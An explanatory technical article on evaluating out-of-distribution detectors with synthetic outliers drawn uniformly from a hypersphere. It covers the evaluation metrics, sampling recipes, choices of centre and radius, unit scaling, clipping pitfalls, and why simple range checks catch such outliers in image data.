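# Testing out-of-distribution detectors with outliers drawn from a high-dimensional sphere

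## Why detectors are tested outside the pixel range

An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector checks whether an input to a machine-learning model resembles the data the model learned from. In-distribution (ID) inputs come from the distribution that supplied the training set, and OOD inputs come from outside it. A classifier needs this check because it assigns one of its known classes to every input. Yoon, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Detectors Through Adversarial Generation of Outliers*, give the example of a traffic-sign classifier that receives a photograph of a cat. The classifier will label the photograph as some traffic sign unless a detector removes it first.

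### From a score to a decision

The detector computes one number for each input x, the detector score S(x), and compares it with a threshold τ. Here, a higher score means a more outlying input. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual rule, which calls x OOD if S(x) > τ and ID otherwise.

Many detectors compute the score from the classifier's output. Suppose the most probable class for the cat photograph is "yield", with probability 0.41. One minus that probability gives a score of 0.59, which is above a threshold of 0.30, so the system rejects the photograph. If the classifier had given "yield" a probability of 0.95, the score would have been 0.05 and the system would have accepted the cat as a road sign. Other detectors ignore the class probabilities and measure how far the input, or the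 network's internal representation of it, is from the training data.

The threshold has to be set using ID data, since nobody knows in advance which outliers will turn up. A typical threshold, according to *How to Exploit Hyperspherical Embeddings for Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (2022), accepts 95% of ID inputs. At that threshold, the detector wrongly flags one genuine traffic sign in twenty.

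### Grading a detector

To grade a detector, researchers compare its scores on a set of ID inputs and a set of OOD inputs, usually by computing the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). The AUROC is the probability that a random OOD input gets a more outlying score than a random ID input. Wu, Hao and colleagues (2026) write this in *CCD* as Pr(s(Z) > s(X)), where Z is an OOD input and X is an ID input. Random scoring gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Below 0.5, the detector tends to rank the outliers as more normal than the real data.

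FPR95, the false positive rate at 95%, is the share of OOD inputs that a detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ID inputs. *OpenOOD* (2022), a widely used benchmark, counts ID inputs as the positives, so an accepted OOD input is a false positive.

If twenty ID inputs have scores 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 20, and four OOD inputs have scores 10.5, 18.5, 25 and 30, there are 80 ways to pair an OOD input with an ID input. The four OOD inputs outscore ten, eighteen, twenty and twenty ID inputs respectively, so the OOD input has the higher score in 68 of the 80 pairs, and the AUROC is 0.85. For FPR95, the threshold must accept nineteen of the twenty ID inputs, so it is 19. Two of the four OOD inputs fall below it, so FPR95 is 50%. Raising the score of 30 to 30,000 changes neither figure, because both depend only on the order of the scores. Giving very remote test points enormous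 scores therefore improves neither metric once those points already score above every ID input.

The mean maximum confidence (MMC) measures the classifier's confidence rather than the ranking. It is the highest class probability the model gives each input, averaged over a test set. With K classes, the MMC cannot be lower than 1/K, and on outliers it should be close to 1/K, at least when the classes are equally common.

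*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) reports all three figures for an ordinary network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes of animals and vehicles. The network's MMC was 0.949 on CIFAR-10 test images and still 0.800 on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. With confidence as the score, the AUROC was 0.850, the same as in the toy example, but the FPR95 was 78.3%, meaning that the detector let through more than three quarters of the house numbers. A detector can therefore have a respectable AUROC and still let through so many outliers that few people would want to deploy it.

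Results also depend heavily on which outliers the tester picks. Near-OOD inputs closely resemble the ID data, while far-OOD inputs are clearly different from it. *Unmasking the Chameleons* (Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and Ciná, 2023) tested both kinds on intensive-care records. The far-OOD tests trained detectors on one hospital database, MIMIC-IV, and took outliers from another, eICU. The near-OOD tests split a single database, for instance treating patients over 70 as ID and everyone else as OOD. One detector was an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs an input, and its reconstruction error served as the OOD score. Trained on MIMIC-IV data, it had an AUROC of 0.998 against eICU and 0.568 against the younger patients, where guessing would give 0.5.

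Even the ID half of a test set can make a detector look better than it is. Wu and colleagues consider an online marketplace where a model sorts listings into product categories. The detector should accept a new seller's listing in a known category, even though it looks unfamiliar, and reject listings in categories absent from the data. When they replaced ID rows from familiar sources with ID rows from new ones, AUROC fell by between 5.2 and 15.8 points (on a scale of 100) for all eight detectors they compared.

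Image researchers also sort outliers by how closely they resemble the ID data. *Scaling for Training Time and Post-hoc Out-of-distribution Detection Enhancement* (2023) uses the benchmark *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023) with the photograph collection ImageNet as ID data. It lists the image sets SSB-hard and NINCO as near-OOD, and iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O as far-OOD. "Far" refers to what the pictures show. The pixel values of a close-up of a woven texture fall within the same limits as those of a photograph of a dog.

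### Data with walls and data without

A program represents an image as a list of coordinates. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 of them, as Yoon and colleagues note. The file format limits standard pixel values to between 0 and 255, and software divides them by 255, so each coordinate lies between 0 and 1. The set of all such lists is the unit hypercube, [0,1]^d with d = 3,072. Every photograph rescaled this way lies in the hypercube, and so does box noise, which is artificial test data whose coordinates are drawn independently and uniformly from [0,1].

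The norm of an input is its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of its squared coordinates, so the point (3, 4) has norm 5. The all-white image, whose coordinates are all 1, has the largest norm in the hypercube, √d, which is about 55.4 for d = 3,072. A hypersphere is the set of all points at a fixed distance from a centre, and a ball is a hypersphere together with its interior.

Authors are not consistent about this last distinction. The survey *Generating Artificial Outliers in the Absence of Genuine Ones* (2020) describes outliers drawn "within a hyper-sphere", meaning the filled ball around all the genuine data. *Restricted Generative Projection for One-Class Classification and Anomaly Detection* (2023) distinguishes "uniform in hypersphere" from "uniform on hypersphere". The difference matters because a point drawn from the interior can land among the genuine data and so not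 be an outlier.

No file format limits the values in a table of measurements. In *Posterior Network*, Charpentier, Zügner and Günnemann (2020) followed the common practice of rescaling each column to [0,1] using the smallest and largest values in the training set. If a column ran from 40 to 180 in training, the rescaled value is (x − 40)/140. A later reading of 250 then becomes 1.5, and a reading of 20 becomes about −0.14. Charpentier and colleagues give values outside the interval as one explanation for why the competing methods had more trouble with tabular data than with images. Sensor readings can also leave the training range when instruments drift or stick, and entering grams where the model expects kilograms multiplies a value by a thousand.

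The range of a network's internal features, the numbers its hidden layers compute, is less obvious. Bounded images can only produce bounded features, but the file format doesn't specify those bounds. Yahiaoui and colleagues estimate the usual range from data: they record the minimum and maximum of each monitored feature over groups of training inputs, then score a new input by how its features fall outside that range. Outliers don't always have unusually large features. In the network that *BootOOD* (2025) examines, the feature vectors of ID images are mostly long and those of real OOD images mostly short. The training method is designed to produce that pattern, so it may not hold elsewhere.

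### What tests inside the hypercube miss

Any finite set of outliers leaves gaps, even inside the hypercube. Yoon and colleagues note that at least seven detectors score almost perfectly with CIFAR-10 as ID data and SVHN, a set of house-number images, as outliers. They then searched, for each SVHN image, for the change in brightness, contrast, saturation and hue that gave it the most normal score from the detector. The AUROC of a detector based on Mahalanobis distance, which adjusts for the spread of the data in each direction, fell from 0.993 to 0.484. CSI, which had scored almost the same on the standard test, fell only from 0.998 to 0.992.

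An image benchmark has no test points outside the hypercube, so it can miss failures there, as an experiment by Hein and colleagues illustrates. They devised a training method, ACET, that adds noise images from inside the hypercube to the training data. It searches around each noise image for the point where the network is most confident, and trains the network to spread its probability evenly over the classes there. They tested the trained networks on fresh noise of the same kind. Separately, they multiplied uniform noise images by a growing factor until the network's confidence in some class reached 99.9%.

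| Training data | AUROC on noise inside the hypercube, ordinary training | Same, ACET | Median factor to reach 99.9% confidence, ordinary training | Same, ACET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.998 | 1.000 | 1.5 | 3.0 × 10¹⁵ |
| SVHN | 0.943 | 1.000 | 28.1 | 49.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.827 | 1.000 | 8.1 | 45.3 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 0.672 | 1.000 | 9.9 | 9.9 |

All four ACET networks have a perfect AUROC on noise inside the hypercube. Outside it, the factor by which noise can be scaled up before they become almost certain of a class ranges from 9.9 to three thousand trillion. On CIFAR-100, ACET raised the AUROC on noise from 0.672 to 1.000 but did not improve the median factor. The ordinary MNIST network has an AUROC of 0.998 on noise, yet noise only one and a half times as large is typically enough to make it almost certain of a digit. The AUROC inside the hypercube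 therefore seems to be a poor predictor of the factor outside it.

The perfect scores are less impressive than they look, because the test noise was generated in the same way as the training noise. The failures on colour images also occurred far outside the pixel range. A uniform noise image with 3,072 coordinates has a norm of about 32, so 45.3 times that is about 1,450, or about 26 times the norm of the all-white image. Hein and colleagues prove that, under a mild condition, the confidence of networks built from the common ReLU activation function tends to 1 with distance in almost every direction, so some failure far enough from the data was to be expected. The experiment therefore does not show how a detector behaves just beyond the data, where a bad sensor reading is more likely to fall.

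A working image pipeline that divides pixel values by 255 never produces a value of 45, but a detector can receive such values if a programmer forgets the division. Tabular and sensor data can contain values far outside the training range even when the pipeline works.

The sphere test draws test points, called sphere outliers, uniformly from a hypersphere centred on the origin. The sphere's radius is the maximum-norm radius R, which is the largest norm among the ID samples. A detector does well if it scores these points as more outlying than ID data. A radius sweep repeats the test on larger and larger spheres to show whether the detector's behaviour changes further out.

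In *Simple Calibration via Geodesic Kernels*, Dey, Xu and colleagues (2022) ran a sweep of this kind on 45 tabular datasets, measuring the model's confidence out to five times the largest training norm. When they trained on the image collections CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, they used the other collections and noise within [0,1] as outliers, all of which lie inside the hypercube.

A sphere outlier is a point in a random direction at a chosen distance, unlike the outliers a detector might meet in use, such as a patient with an unusual illness or a cat among traffic signs. This makes results on the sphere hard to interpret. A failure could reveal a fault that would also let through realistic inputs, or a weakness confined to points that never occur. If the detector passes, it may have responded only to the points' large norm, which a single line of code can measure.

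## Generating the outliers and scoring the detector

Given a trained detector and ID data with d coordinates per input, the test has five steps.

1. Fix the preprocessing. Apply the same rescaling to the training data that the model's inputs undergo in use, and change nothing afterwards.
2. Compute the norm of every training input and take the largest as R.
3. Draw a vector g of d independent numbers from the standard normal distribution, which has mean 0 and variance 1. Return the point z = R·g/‖g‖, where ‖g‖ is the norm of g. Repeat this, say, 1,000 times.
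4. Score the sphere outliers, and also score ID test inputs that played no part in training.
5. Report the AUROC and FPR95. If the score is a classifier's confidence, report the MMC too.

With three coordinates, suppose R is 6 and the draw is g = (1, −2, 2). The norm of g is 3, so the outlier is (2, −4, 4), which has norm 6. In Python, steps 2 and 3 take three lines:

```
R = np.linalg.norm(X_train, axis=1).max()
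g = rng.standard_normal((1000, d))
Z = R * g / np.linalg.norm(g, axis=1, keepdims=True)
```

The ID inputs in step 4 have to be new because some detectors score their own training data as more in-distribution than new ID data. For example, a detector that measures the distance to the nearest training input gives every training input a score of 0. Dey and colleagues drew 1,000 outliers for each sphere, which is enough for most purposes because the standard error of an FPR95 or MMC from 1,000 random outliers is at most about 0.016.

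The MMC can mislead when some classes are more common than others, and Dey and colleagues use a stricter measure, the OOD calibration error. It is the average absolute difference, across the outliers, between the model's highest class probability and the frequency of the most common class. Suppose 70% of the training data belongs to one of two classes, and the model's highest probability is 0.9 on half of the sphere outliers and 0.5 on the other half. The MMC is 0.7, which looks ideal, but the calibration error is 0.2. The calibration error can also mislead, since a model that always gave probability 0.7 to the rarer class would have an error of zero.

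### Why the directions are uniform

The numbers in g are independent, so their joint density is the product of d bell curves. Multiplying the curves adds their exponents, which gives (2π)^(−d/2) · exp(−‖g‖²/2). This density depends only on the length of g, so all directions are equally likely. Dividing by ‖g‖ discards the length and keeps the direction, and multiplying by R puts the point on the sphere. Marbut, McKinney-Bock and Wheeler use the same method in *Reliable Measures of Spread in High Dimensional Latent Spaces* (2023) and credit it to a 1959 note by M. E. Muller.

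Most other distributions would favour some directions. If points are drawn uniformly from the square with corners at (±1, ±1), directions near a diagonal come up twice as often as directions near an axis, because the square extends √2 units along each diagonal but only 1 unit along each axis. For a cube in ten dimensions, the ratio is 100,000. Rescaled box noise would be even worse, because its coordinates are all positive and so it could cover only 1/2^d of the sphere.

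### Tax and Duin's ball

Researchers surrounded data with artificial outliers long before they worried about overconfident image classifiers. In *Uniform Object Generation for Optimizing One-class Classifiers*, Tax and Duin (2001) drew outliers from a filled ball to tune a classifier rather than to test one. A one-class classifier learns from examples of a single class, the target class, and should reject everything else. Their example is a machine with plenty of measurements from normal operation and almost none from faults.

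Their classifier, the support vector data description, starts from the smallest ball that holds nearly all the training data. It minimises R² + C·Σξᵢ, where R is the ball's radius, ξᵢ measures how far training point i falls outside it, and C sets how heavily the classifier penalises points left outside. The kernel width controls how closely the boundary can fit the data.

Normal data alone is not enough to choose both settings, because a boundary that accepts everything never rejects a normal measurement. Tax and Duin therefore scattered artificial outliers uniformly over a region around the data. The share of these outliers that the classifier accepts estimates the fraction of the region inside its boundary. They chose the two settings to minimise a weighted sum of this share and the estimated share of normal data that the classifier rejects.

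This only works if some of the artificial outliers land inside the boundary. If the data fill a cube with edges of length 1 and the outliers fill a cube with edges of length 1.1, the outer cube has 2.6 times the volume of the inner one in 10 dimensions, 6.7 times in 20 and about 117 times in 50. (The paper's figure for 20 dimensions, more than 3,000, is a mistake.) Most points in a large box lie in its corners, far from the data, so Tax and Duin replaced the box with a ball, hoping for a tighter fit.

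The cube's corners take up a surprising amount of its volume. *Restricted Generative Projection for One-Class Classification and Anomaly Detection* gives the ratio of a ball's volume to that of the cube that just contains it as π^(d/2) / (d · 2^(d−1) · Γ(d/2)), where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions.

| Dimensions | Ball's share of the cube | Cube points drawn per point inside the ball |
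|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.785 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 0.524 | 1.9 |
| 10 | 0.0025 | 400 |
| 20 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 40 million |

Drawing points from the cube and keeping those inside the ball is impractical beyond a dozen or so dimensions. Tax and Duin instead started from a Gaussian vector and kept its direction but changed its length. They converted its squared length into a number u, uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and used u to set the new length. For a ball of radius 1 in d dimensions, that length should be u^(1/d). Their paper gives the exponent as 2/d, which puts too many points near the centre.

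A box can fit the data more tightly than a ball. If the data fill a cube, the smallest ball around them has about 249 times the cube's volume in 10 dimensions and about 250,000 times in 20. The ball is the better choice when the corners of the box are empty, as they were in Tax and Duin's experiments.

In one of these experiments, they trained the classifier on handwritten threes, compressed from 1,024 pixel values to about 30 coordinates. When they turned artificial outliers back into images, those drawn from the ball had dark backgrounds like the real digits, while those drawn from a box had backgrounds in all shades of grey. Even with the ball, they needed 100,000 artificial outliers to get a usable estimate. The tuned classifier rejected 24 of the 200 test images. One of those 24 was a thirteen, included in the data by mistake.

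Another experiment compared the two shapes directly. The classifier had to recognise one texture from patches of 16 by 16 pixels, with patches of a different texture as the real outliers. Tax and Duin compressed the patches to varying numbers of coordinates, tuned the classifier on artificial outliers and then tested it on the real ones.

| Source of artificial outliers | Coordinates | Artificial outliers accepted | Target patches rejected | Real outliers accepted |
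|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball | 12 | 4.99% | 6.5% | 15.6% |
| Box | 12 | 0.01% | 1.6% | 50.7% |
| Ball | 35 | 1.44% | 3.0% | 40.0% |
| Ball | 160 | 0.00% | 4.9% | 41.9% |

When the artificial outliers were drawn from the box, almost none landed inside the classifier's boundary, even in 12 dimensions. The boundary therefore stayed too loose, and the classifier accepted half of the real outliers. The same thing happened with the ball in 160 dimensions. Tax and Duin concluded that their method was feasible up to about 30 dimensions, and Khan and Madden (2013) repeat this figure in their review of the field, *One-Class Classification*.

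That limit does not apply to the sphere test. Tax and Duin needed points inside the boundary to measure its volume, but the sphere test needs points outside the data, which are as easy to draw in 3,000 dimensions as in three. Another of their results is more worrying for anyone who uses artificial outliers. On a different pair of textures, the tuned classifier accepted 9.9% of the artificial outliers but 98.9% of the real ones. The real outliers formed a tight cluster inside the target data, so rejecting distant points would not have helped.

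### Other ways to make outliers

In *Generating Artificial Outliers in the Absence of Genuine Ones*, Steinbuss and Böhm survey published outlier generators. The most common draws points uniformly from a box around the data. Some authors bound the box by the smallest and largest value in each column, and others widen that range by 10% or 20%. The survey lists Tax and Duin's method as "unifSphere".

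Several generators place outliers closer to the data. One, "maniSamp", puts a small ball around every genuine point, with a radius equal to the average distance to the point's nearest neighbours. Others add noise to genuine points, or train a neural network to produce points where data are sparse. At the other extreme, "gaussTail" draws every coordinate from more than three standard deviations away from its column's mean.

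The sphere test is most like unifSphere, but it uses only the surface of the ball and fixes the centre in advance. It also needs points far from all the data, because it tests how a detector behaves there. Most of the work in the survey instead uses artificial outliers to train or tune a detector. Steinbuss and Böhm point out that distant points are of little use for this, since they are trivial to classify and can even pull the detector's boundary away from where it should be.

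### Centre

The steps above centre the sphere on the origin. To centre it on the data mean m, take R as the largest distance from m to any training input, and return m + R·g/‖g‖. If the preprocessing subtracts each column's mean, the two versions are the same.

Otherwise the two spheres can be very different. Suppose two thermometers both read about 20 °C and no training input is more than 3 degrees from the mean, (20, 20). The sphere around the mean has a radius of at most 3, while the sphere around the origin has a radius of about 30. Converting the readings to kelvin increases the radius around the origin to about 415. The sphere around the mean moves with the data but stays the same size.

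Khan and Madden describe a similar weakness in one-class classifiers, which they call the "problem of origin". These classifiers use the origin as an assumption about where abnormal inputs lie. The assumption is easier to defend for images, where zero means black. In a table of measurements, the position of zero is often just a result of the units chosen, so the mean is the safer centre.

In its theoretical analysis, *ATOM* (2020), a method that trains detectors on selected outliers, places the outliers on a sphere around the mean μ. The sphere's radius is σ_o·√d, where σ_o is larger than the corresponding spread σ of the ID data. The outliers need not be uniformly distributed, but every part of the sphere must get at least a fixed fraction of the share it would get under a uniform distribution.

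Centring is easy to get wrong in code. An example in the documentation of *Soft Brownian Offset*, a Python library for generating outliers, adds the data mean to points around the origin and then multiplies the result by the standard deviation. This puts the centre at the mean times the standard deviation. The example also takes the number of dimensions from `X.ndim`, which is 2 for any table. That gives the right number for the example data, which have two columns, but anyone who copies the code for a wider table will get two-dimensional outliers.

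### Radius

The maximum norm of the training inputs is a natural choice for the radius R because almost no ID input lies beyond it. If a test input comes from the same distribution as the n training inputs, the probability that its norm exceeds R is at most 1/(n + 1). With 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images, the expected number of test images outside the sphere is at most 0.17.

The drawback is that R depends on the sample size as well as the distribution. This hardly matters for well-behaved data. With standard normal data in 784 dimensions, for example, the largest norm is about 30.3 among 1,000 inputs and 31.5 among a million. But if doubling a norm threshold makes inputs above it only four times rarer, as can happen with sums of money, R grows roughly with the square root of the sample size, so a thousand times as much data makes it about 32 times larger. Two teams testing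 the same detector on samples of different sizes would then use very different spheres.

A single corrupt record can do even more damage. Suppose 9,999 records have norms below 12, and one, entered in grams instead of kilograms, has a norm of 3,000. R is 3,000, so every outlier is at least 250 times as far from the origin as any correct record. A detector could fail on every input with a norm between 12 and 2,000 and still pass the test.

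A high percentile of the norms is more robust. The bad record barely affects the 99.9th percentile of those 10,000 norms, which leaves about ten records outside the sphere. However, a few genuine inputs now lie further out than the outliers, so a detector that correctly gives those inputs higher scores loses a little AUROC. Tax and Duin's constant C makes the same compromise, since it effectively caps the fraction of training data that the ball may leave out. *Restricted Generative Projection* uses a similar method to sample a Gaussian cut off at a fixed radius. It draws more points than it needs, discards those with the largest norms and uses the largest remaining norm as the radius.

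It makes sense to compute both the maximum and the 99.9th percentile before running the test. Either will do if the maximum is only slightly larger, but if it is 250 times as large, the record that produced it needs checking.

### Surface or ball

Drawing outliers from the whole ball instead of only its surface would make almost no difference in high dimensions. The volume of a d-dimensional ball is proportional to its radius to the power d, so a point drawn uniformly from the ball has a probability of 1 − 0.99^d of landing in the outermost 1% of the radius. That probability is 2% in 2 dimensions, 26% in 30 and 99.96% in 784, the number of pixels in an MNIST image.

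Marbut and colleagues measured the same convergence. They drew 250·d points from a filled ball and from its surface, and used the distances between neighbouring points to measure how evenly each sample filled the space. On their scale, where 1 means as well spread as a Gaussian, the ball scored 0.975 in 2 dimensions and the surface scored 0.132. In 100 dimensions, the scores were 1.0023 and 1.0024.

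In low dimensions, it is better to draw outliers from the surface of the sphere than from the whole ball. A quarter of the points in a two-dimensional ball lie within half the radius of the centre, where they may well fall among the ID data. The detector would then be penalised for accepting points that look normal.

A tester who wants a filled ball can use the corrected form of Tax and Duin's recipe, which sets each point's distance from the centre to R·u^(1/d). A common mistake is to use R·u, which puts half of the points within half the radius of the centre. In ten dimensions, only about one in a thousand should be there.

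### One radius or several

A detector might behave differently just inside and just outside R, so a single exact radius is a rather fragile choice. One remedy is to vary the radius a little from point to point. Möller, Botache and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-distribution Detection and Generation using Soft Brownian Offset Sampling and Autoencoders*, describe a version called Gaussian Hyperspheric Offset, which generates points as

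z = μ·s/‖s‖ + σ·n,

where s and n are independent standard normal vectors. The first term is a point on a sphere of radius μ (a number here, not a mean), and the second adds noise of size σ to every coordinate.

μ is only roughly the most likely radius, as the paper describes it, and only in low dimensions. The noise has d coordinates and adds about σ²d to the squared length, so a typical point has norm √(μ² + σ²d). Möller and colleagues used μ = 9 and σ = 0.8 to make outliers from the compressed representation of synthetic sine waves. With these settings, the typical norm is 9.1 in 2 dimensions, 9.7 in 20 and 24.1 in 784, where the noise contributes more to the length than the sphere does. Drawing one random number per point and using it to change only the point's length would vary the radius without changing the direction.

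Möller and colleagues also warn that the method assumes normally distributed data. It puts a round shell around data of any shape, so if the data form two interlocking crescents, no outliers fall in the gap between them, whatever the radius. Their alternative, Soft Brownian Offset, starts from a real data point and moves it in random steps until it is far enough from all the data, so it can place outliers in such gaps.

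A radius sweep is more informative than jitter because it shows how the result depends on distance. Before their sweep, Dey and colleagues divided each training set by its largest norm, which makes R equal to 1. It is best to draw the directions once and multiply the same points by each radius, so that any change along the curve is due to the radius and not to new random directions.

The shape of the curve can depend heavily on the metric. If a detector's score is the norm of the input, all the outliers on one sphere have the same score. The FPR95 then drops from 100% to 0% as the radius passes the 95th percentile of the ID norms, while the AUROC rises gradually over the whole range of ID norms. A sweep has to start below R to show this transition, because the detector is already perfect at R.

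The radii should be multiples of R or of some other measure of the data's size. In one simulation, Dey and colleagues kept the radius at 20 while increasing the number of dimensions. If the data are in their original units, outliers at a fixed radius become less extreme relative to the data as dimensions are added, because the data vectors get longer. A standard normal vector has a typical norm of about 3.2 in 10 dimensions and 10 in 100, so a radius of 20 is about six times the typical norm in 10 dimensions but only twice the typical norm in 100.

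### Units

The norm adds up squared values from every column, so columns with large numbers dominate it. In a table with incomes near 50,000 and ages near 40, R is at least 50,000, and the sphere extends equally far in both columns. Half of the outliers therefore have an age above 35,000 or below minus 35,000. A detector can pass this test by checking only the age column, so the result doesn't measure how it handles unusual incomes.

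The usual remedy is to standardise each column by subtracting its training mean and dividing by its training standard deviation. A radius of 4 then means four standard deviations, whatever the units. Dividing the whole table by its largest norm isn't enough, because age stays just as small relative to income.

Standardising can also make the outliers less strange than a tester might expect. Suppose incomes have a mean of 50,000 and a standard deviation of 15,000, and ages have a mean of 40 years and a standard deviation of 12. On a sphere of radius 4, the point halfway between the two positive axes is 2.8 standard deviations above the mean in both columns. It represents a 74-year-old with an income of about 92,000, who could easily exist.

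Categorical columns are harder to handle. Software often represents marital status as a set of columns containing 0 or 1, but a sphere outlier might have −0.6 in the "married" column and 1.3 in the "divorced" column. A detector could catch it just by checking for values other than 0 and 1. Dey and colleagues excluded every dataset with categorical columns or missing values, so their sweeps cover only numerical tables.

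For images, the main choice is whether to insert the outliers before or after normalisation. Many image models rescale pixel values to [0,1], then normalise them by subtracting a mean and dividing by a standard deviation for each colour channel. A sphere centred on the origin before normalisation is no longer one afterwards. Either choice is defensible, but R and the outliers must come from the same stage.

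### Clipping

Image software often clips values to the permitted range, which invalidates the test. On a sphere of radius R around the origin, each coordinate of an outlier is approximately normal, with mean 0 and standard deviation R/√d. For colour images with 3,072 coordinates and R = 40, the standard deviation is 0.72, so about half of the coordinates are negative and another 8% are above 1. Clipping sets the negative coordinates to 0 and those above 1 to 1, which reduces the norm from 40 to about 24. The detector then receives an ordinary noise image from within the hypercube.

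Saving the outliers as image files has the same effect, because an 8-bit file can hold only whole numbers from 0 to 255. Some conversions wrap values around instead of clipping them. Multiplying a coordinate of 1.2 by 255 gives 306, which wraps around to 50, so a value brighter than white becomes dark grey. The program doesn't crash, so the tester may report a result for points that the detector never received.

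The safest check is to record each outlier's minimum, maximum and norm as it enters the model and compare them with the sampler's output. If the deployed system also clips its inputs, the tester should run the test without clipping to measure the detector itself, and again with clipping to measure the system people use. Clipping changes every input from outside the hypercube before it reaches the model.

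## Where the outliers lie and which simple rules catch them

When the ID data are images, sphere outliers are so different from them that rules with no learning can tell the two apart. For example, a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has d = 3,072 values. Dividing its norm by √d, about 55.4, gives its root-mean-square pixel value, a rough measure of brightness. If the brightest training image has a root-mean-square value of 0.9, the sphere's radius is R = 0.9 × 55.4, or about 49.9. A more ordinary image might have a value of 0.5, and so a norm of 27.7.

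### Half of the coordinates are negative

Each coordinate of a sphere outlier has mean 0. Its standard deviation is R/√d, or 0.9 here, because the squares of the d coordinates add up to R² and the coordinates all have the same distribution.

We can find the shape of the distribution by shrinking the sphere to radius 1 and slicing it at height t along one axis. Each slice is a sphere with one fewer dimension and radius √(1 − t²), so the slices near the middle are the largest. *Accumulated Random Distances in High Dimensions* (2020) uses these slices to show that the density of t in d dimensions is proportional to (1 − t²)^((d−3)/2). In three dimensions the exponent is 0, so all heights are equally likely. In 3,072 dimensions the density is almost exactly proportional to exp(−dt²/2), a bell curve with variance 1/d.

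A bell curve with standard deviation 0.9 has half of its area below 0 and another 13% above 1, so about 63% of a typical outlier's coordinates fall outside [0,1]. About 1,536 coordinates are negative, 409 are brighter than white, and the remaining 1,127 are valid pixel values.

An outlier can lie in the hypercube only if none of its coordinates is negative. Each coordinate is equally likely to be positive or negative, independently of the others, so the chance that none is negative is 2⁻³⁰⁷², or about 10⁻⁹²⁵.

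The outliers fall outside the pixel range of 0 to 1 because of their individual coordinates, not their norm. A plain grey image with every pixel at 0.9 has the same norm as the outliers, and an all-white image has a larger one, 55.4. Half of the coordinates would be negative even on a sphere of radius 1, which is a smaller norm than almost any photograph has. Removing the minus signs from the outliers at R = 49.9 would still leave 27% of the coordinates above 1.

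### Every outlier is at right angles to every image

The cosine of the angle between two vectors is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Because the outliers are equally likely to point in any direction, the cosine between an outlier and any fixed image has the same distribution as the height t above. Its mean is 0 and its standard deviation is 1/√3072, or 0.018, so the angle is typically within about a degree of 90 degrees.

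*Mathematics of Data Science* (Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer, 2026) describes the same effect by choosing any direction in a ball as north. In high dimensions, nearly all of the ball's volume lies close to the equator. In two dimensions, a band around the equator has to be almost as wide as the disc to hold 99% of it, but in 3,072 dimensions, a band less than 0.1 wide holds 99% of a ball of radius 1. The direction of any training image can serve as north, so the outliers lie near the equator relative to every training image.

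Angles far from 90 degrees are extremely rare. *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres* (Cai, Fan and Jiang, 2013) gives the density of the angle θ as proportional to (sin θ)^(d−2). With d = 3,072, the probability that an outlier's angle differs from 90 degrees by more than 10 degrees is below 10⁻²¹.

*LoFT* (2025), a method for fine-tuning classifiers when some classes are rare, gives a similar bound for a classifier that accepts an input into a class if its angle to the class's central direction is at most θ. A uniformly random direction in d dimensions falls within that angle with probability at most exp(−d·cos²θ/2). For cos θ = 0.8 and d = 3,072, that is about 10⁻⁴²⁷. The bound assumes that OOD inputs point in uniformly random directions, as sphere outliers do by design, but real OOD inputs may well share a direction with the ID data.

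Images, treated as vectors, point in broadly similar directions. Their pixel values are never negative, so no two images can be more than 90 degrees apart. Two independent box-noise images have a cosine of about 0.75, even though they share only their pixel range. For two ordinary photographs, 0.8 is a reasonable working figure.

### Distances

By the law of cosines, the distance between an outlier and an image of norm r is √(R² + r² − 2Rr·cos θ), which is close to √(R² + r²) because cos θ is close to 0.

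| Pair | Cosine | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Two ordinary images, norm 27.7 | 0.8 | 17.5 |
| Two box-noise images, norm 32.0 | 0.75 | 22.6 |
| Sphere outlier and black image | undefined | 49.9 |
| Sphere outlier and ordinary image | 0 ± 0.018 | 57.1 ± 0.4 |
| Two sphere outliers | 0 ± 0.018 | 70.5 ± 0.6 |

An outlier is more than three times as far from an ordinary image as two ordinary images are from each other, and it is further still from other outliers. Tan, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Hyperspherical Consistency Regularization*, quote the general result that the distance between two random points on a sphere of radius a in d dimensions is roughly normal, with mean √2·a and variance a²/(2d). The outliers therefore don't form a cluster, and proximity to known outliers is little help in recognising new ones.

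Comparing the outliers with a large training set makes little difference. 1,000 outliers and 50,000 images form 50 million pairs, and the largest cosine among them is unlikely to be much above 0.1. If no cosine exceeds 0.1, every image, whatever its brightness, is at least 49.6 from every outlier. The nearest training image is usually one of the darkest, since √(R² + r²) is smallest when r is small. A detector that uses the distance to the nearest training image would therefore compare most outliers with the same few nearly black images.

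The two closest outliers are not very close to each other either. Cai and colleagues' results imply that the largest cosine among n random directions is roughly √(4 ln n/d) when d is large, or about 0.09 for 1,000 outliers. Harikumar and Rana (2025), in *TRUST*, give √(2 ln n/d) for the size of the most extreme cosine, which is too small because n points form about n²/2 pairs. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, drew 10,000 random points on a sphere of radius 1 in 500 dimensions. The nearest two were 1.25 apart, compared with 1.41 for a typical pair.

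### Three rules that need no learning

A range check flags an input if any coordinate lies outside [0,1]. It accepts every valid image, and its chance of missing an outlier is below 10⁻⁹²⁴, so its AUROC is 1 and its FPR95 is 0.

The mean pixel value works almost as well. The mean of an outlier's 3,072 coordinates is near 0, with a standard deviation of 0.9/√3072, or 0.016. An ordinary image might have a mean of 0.43, which is more than 26 standard deviations away. A rule that flags every input with a mean below 0.08 would catch all but about one outlier in three million. It would also flag nearly black photographs, so it only suits datasets where those are uncommon.

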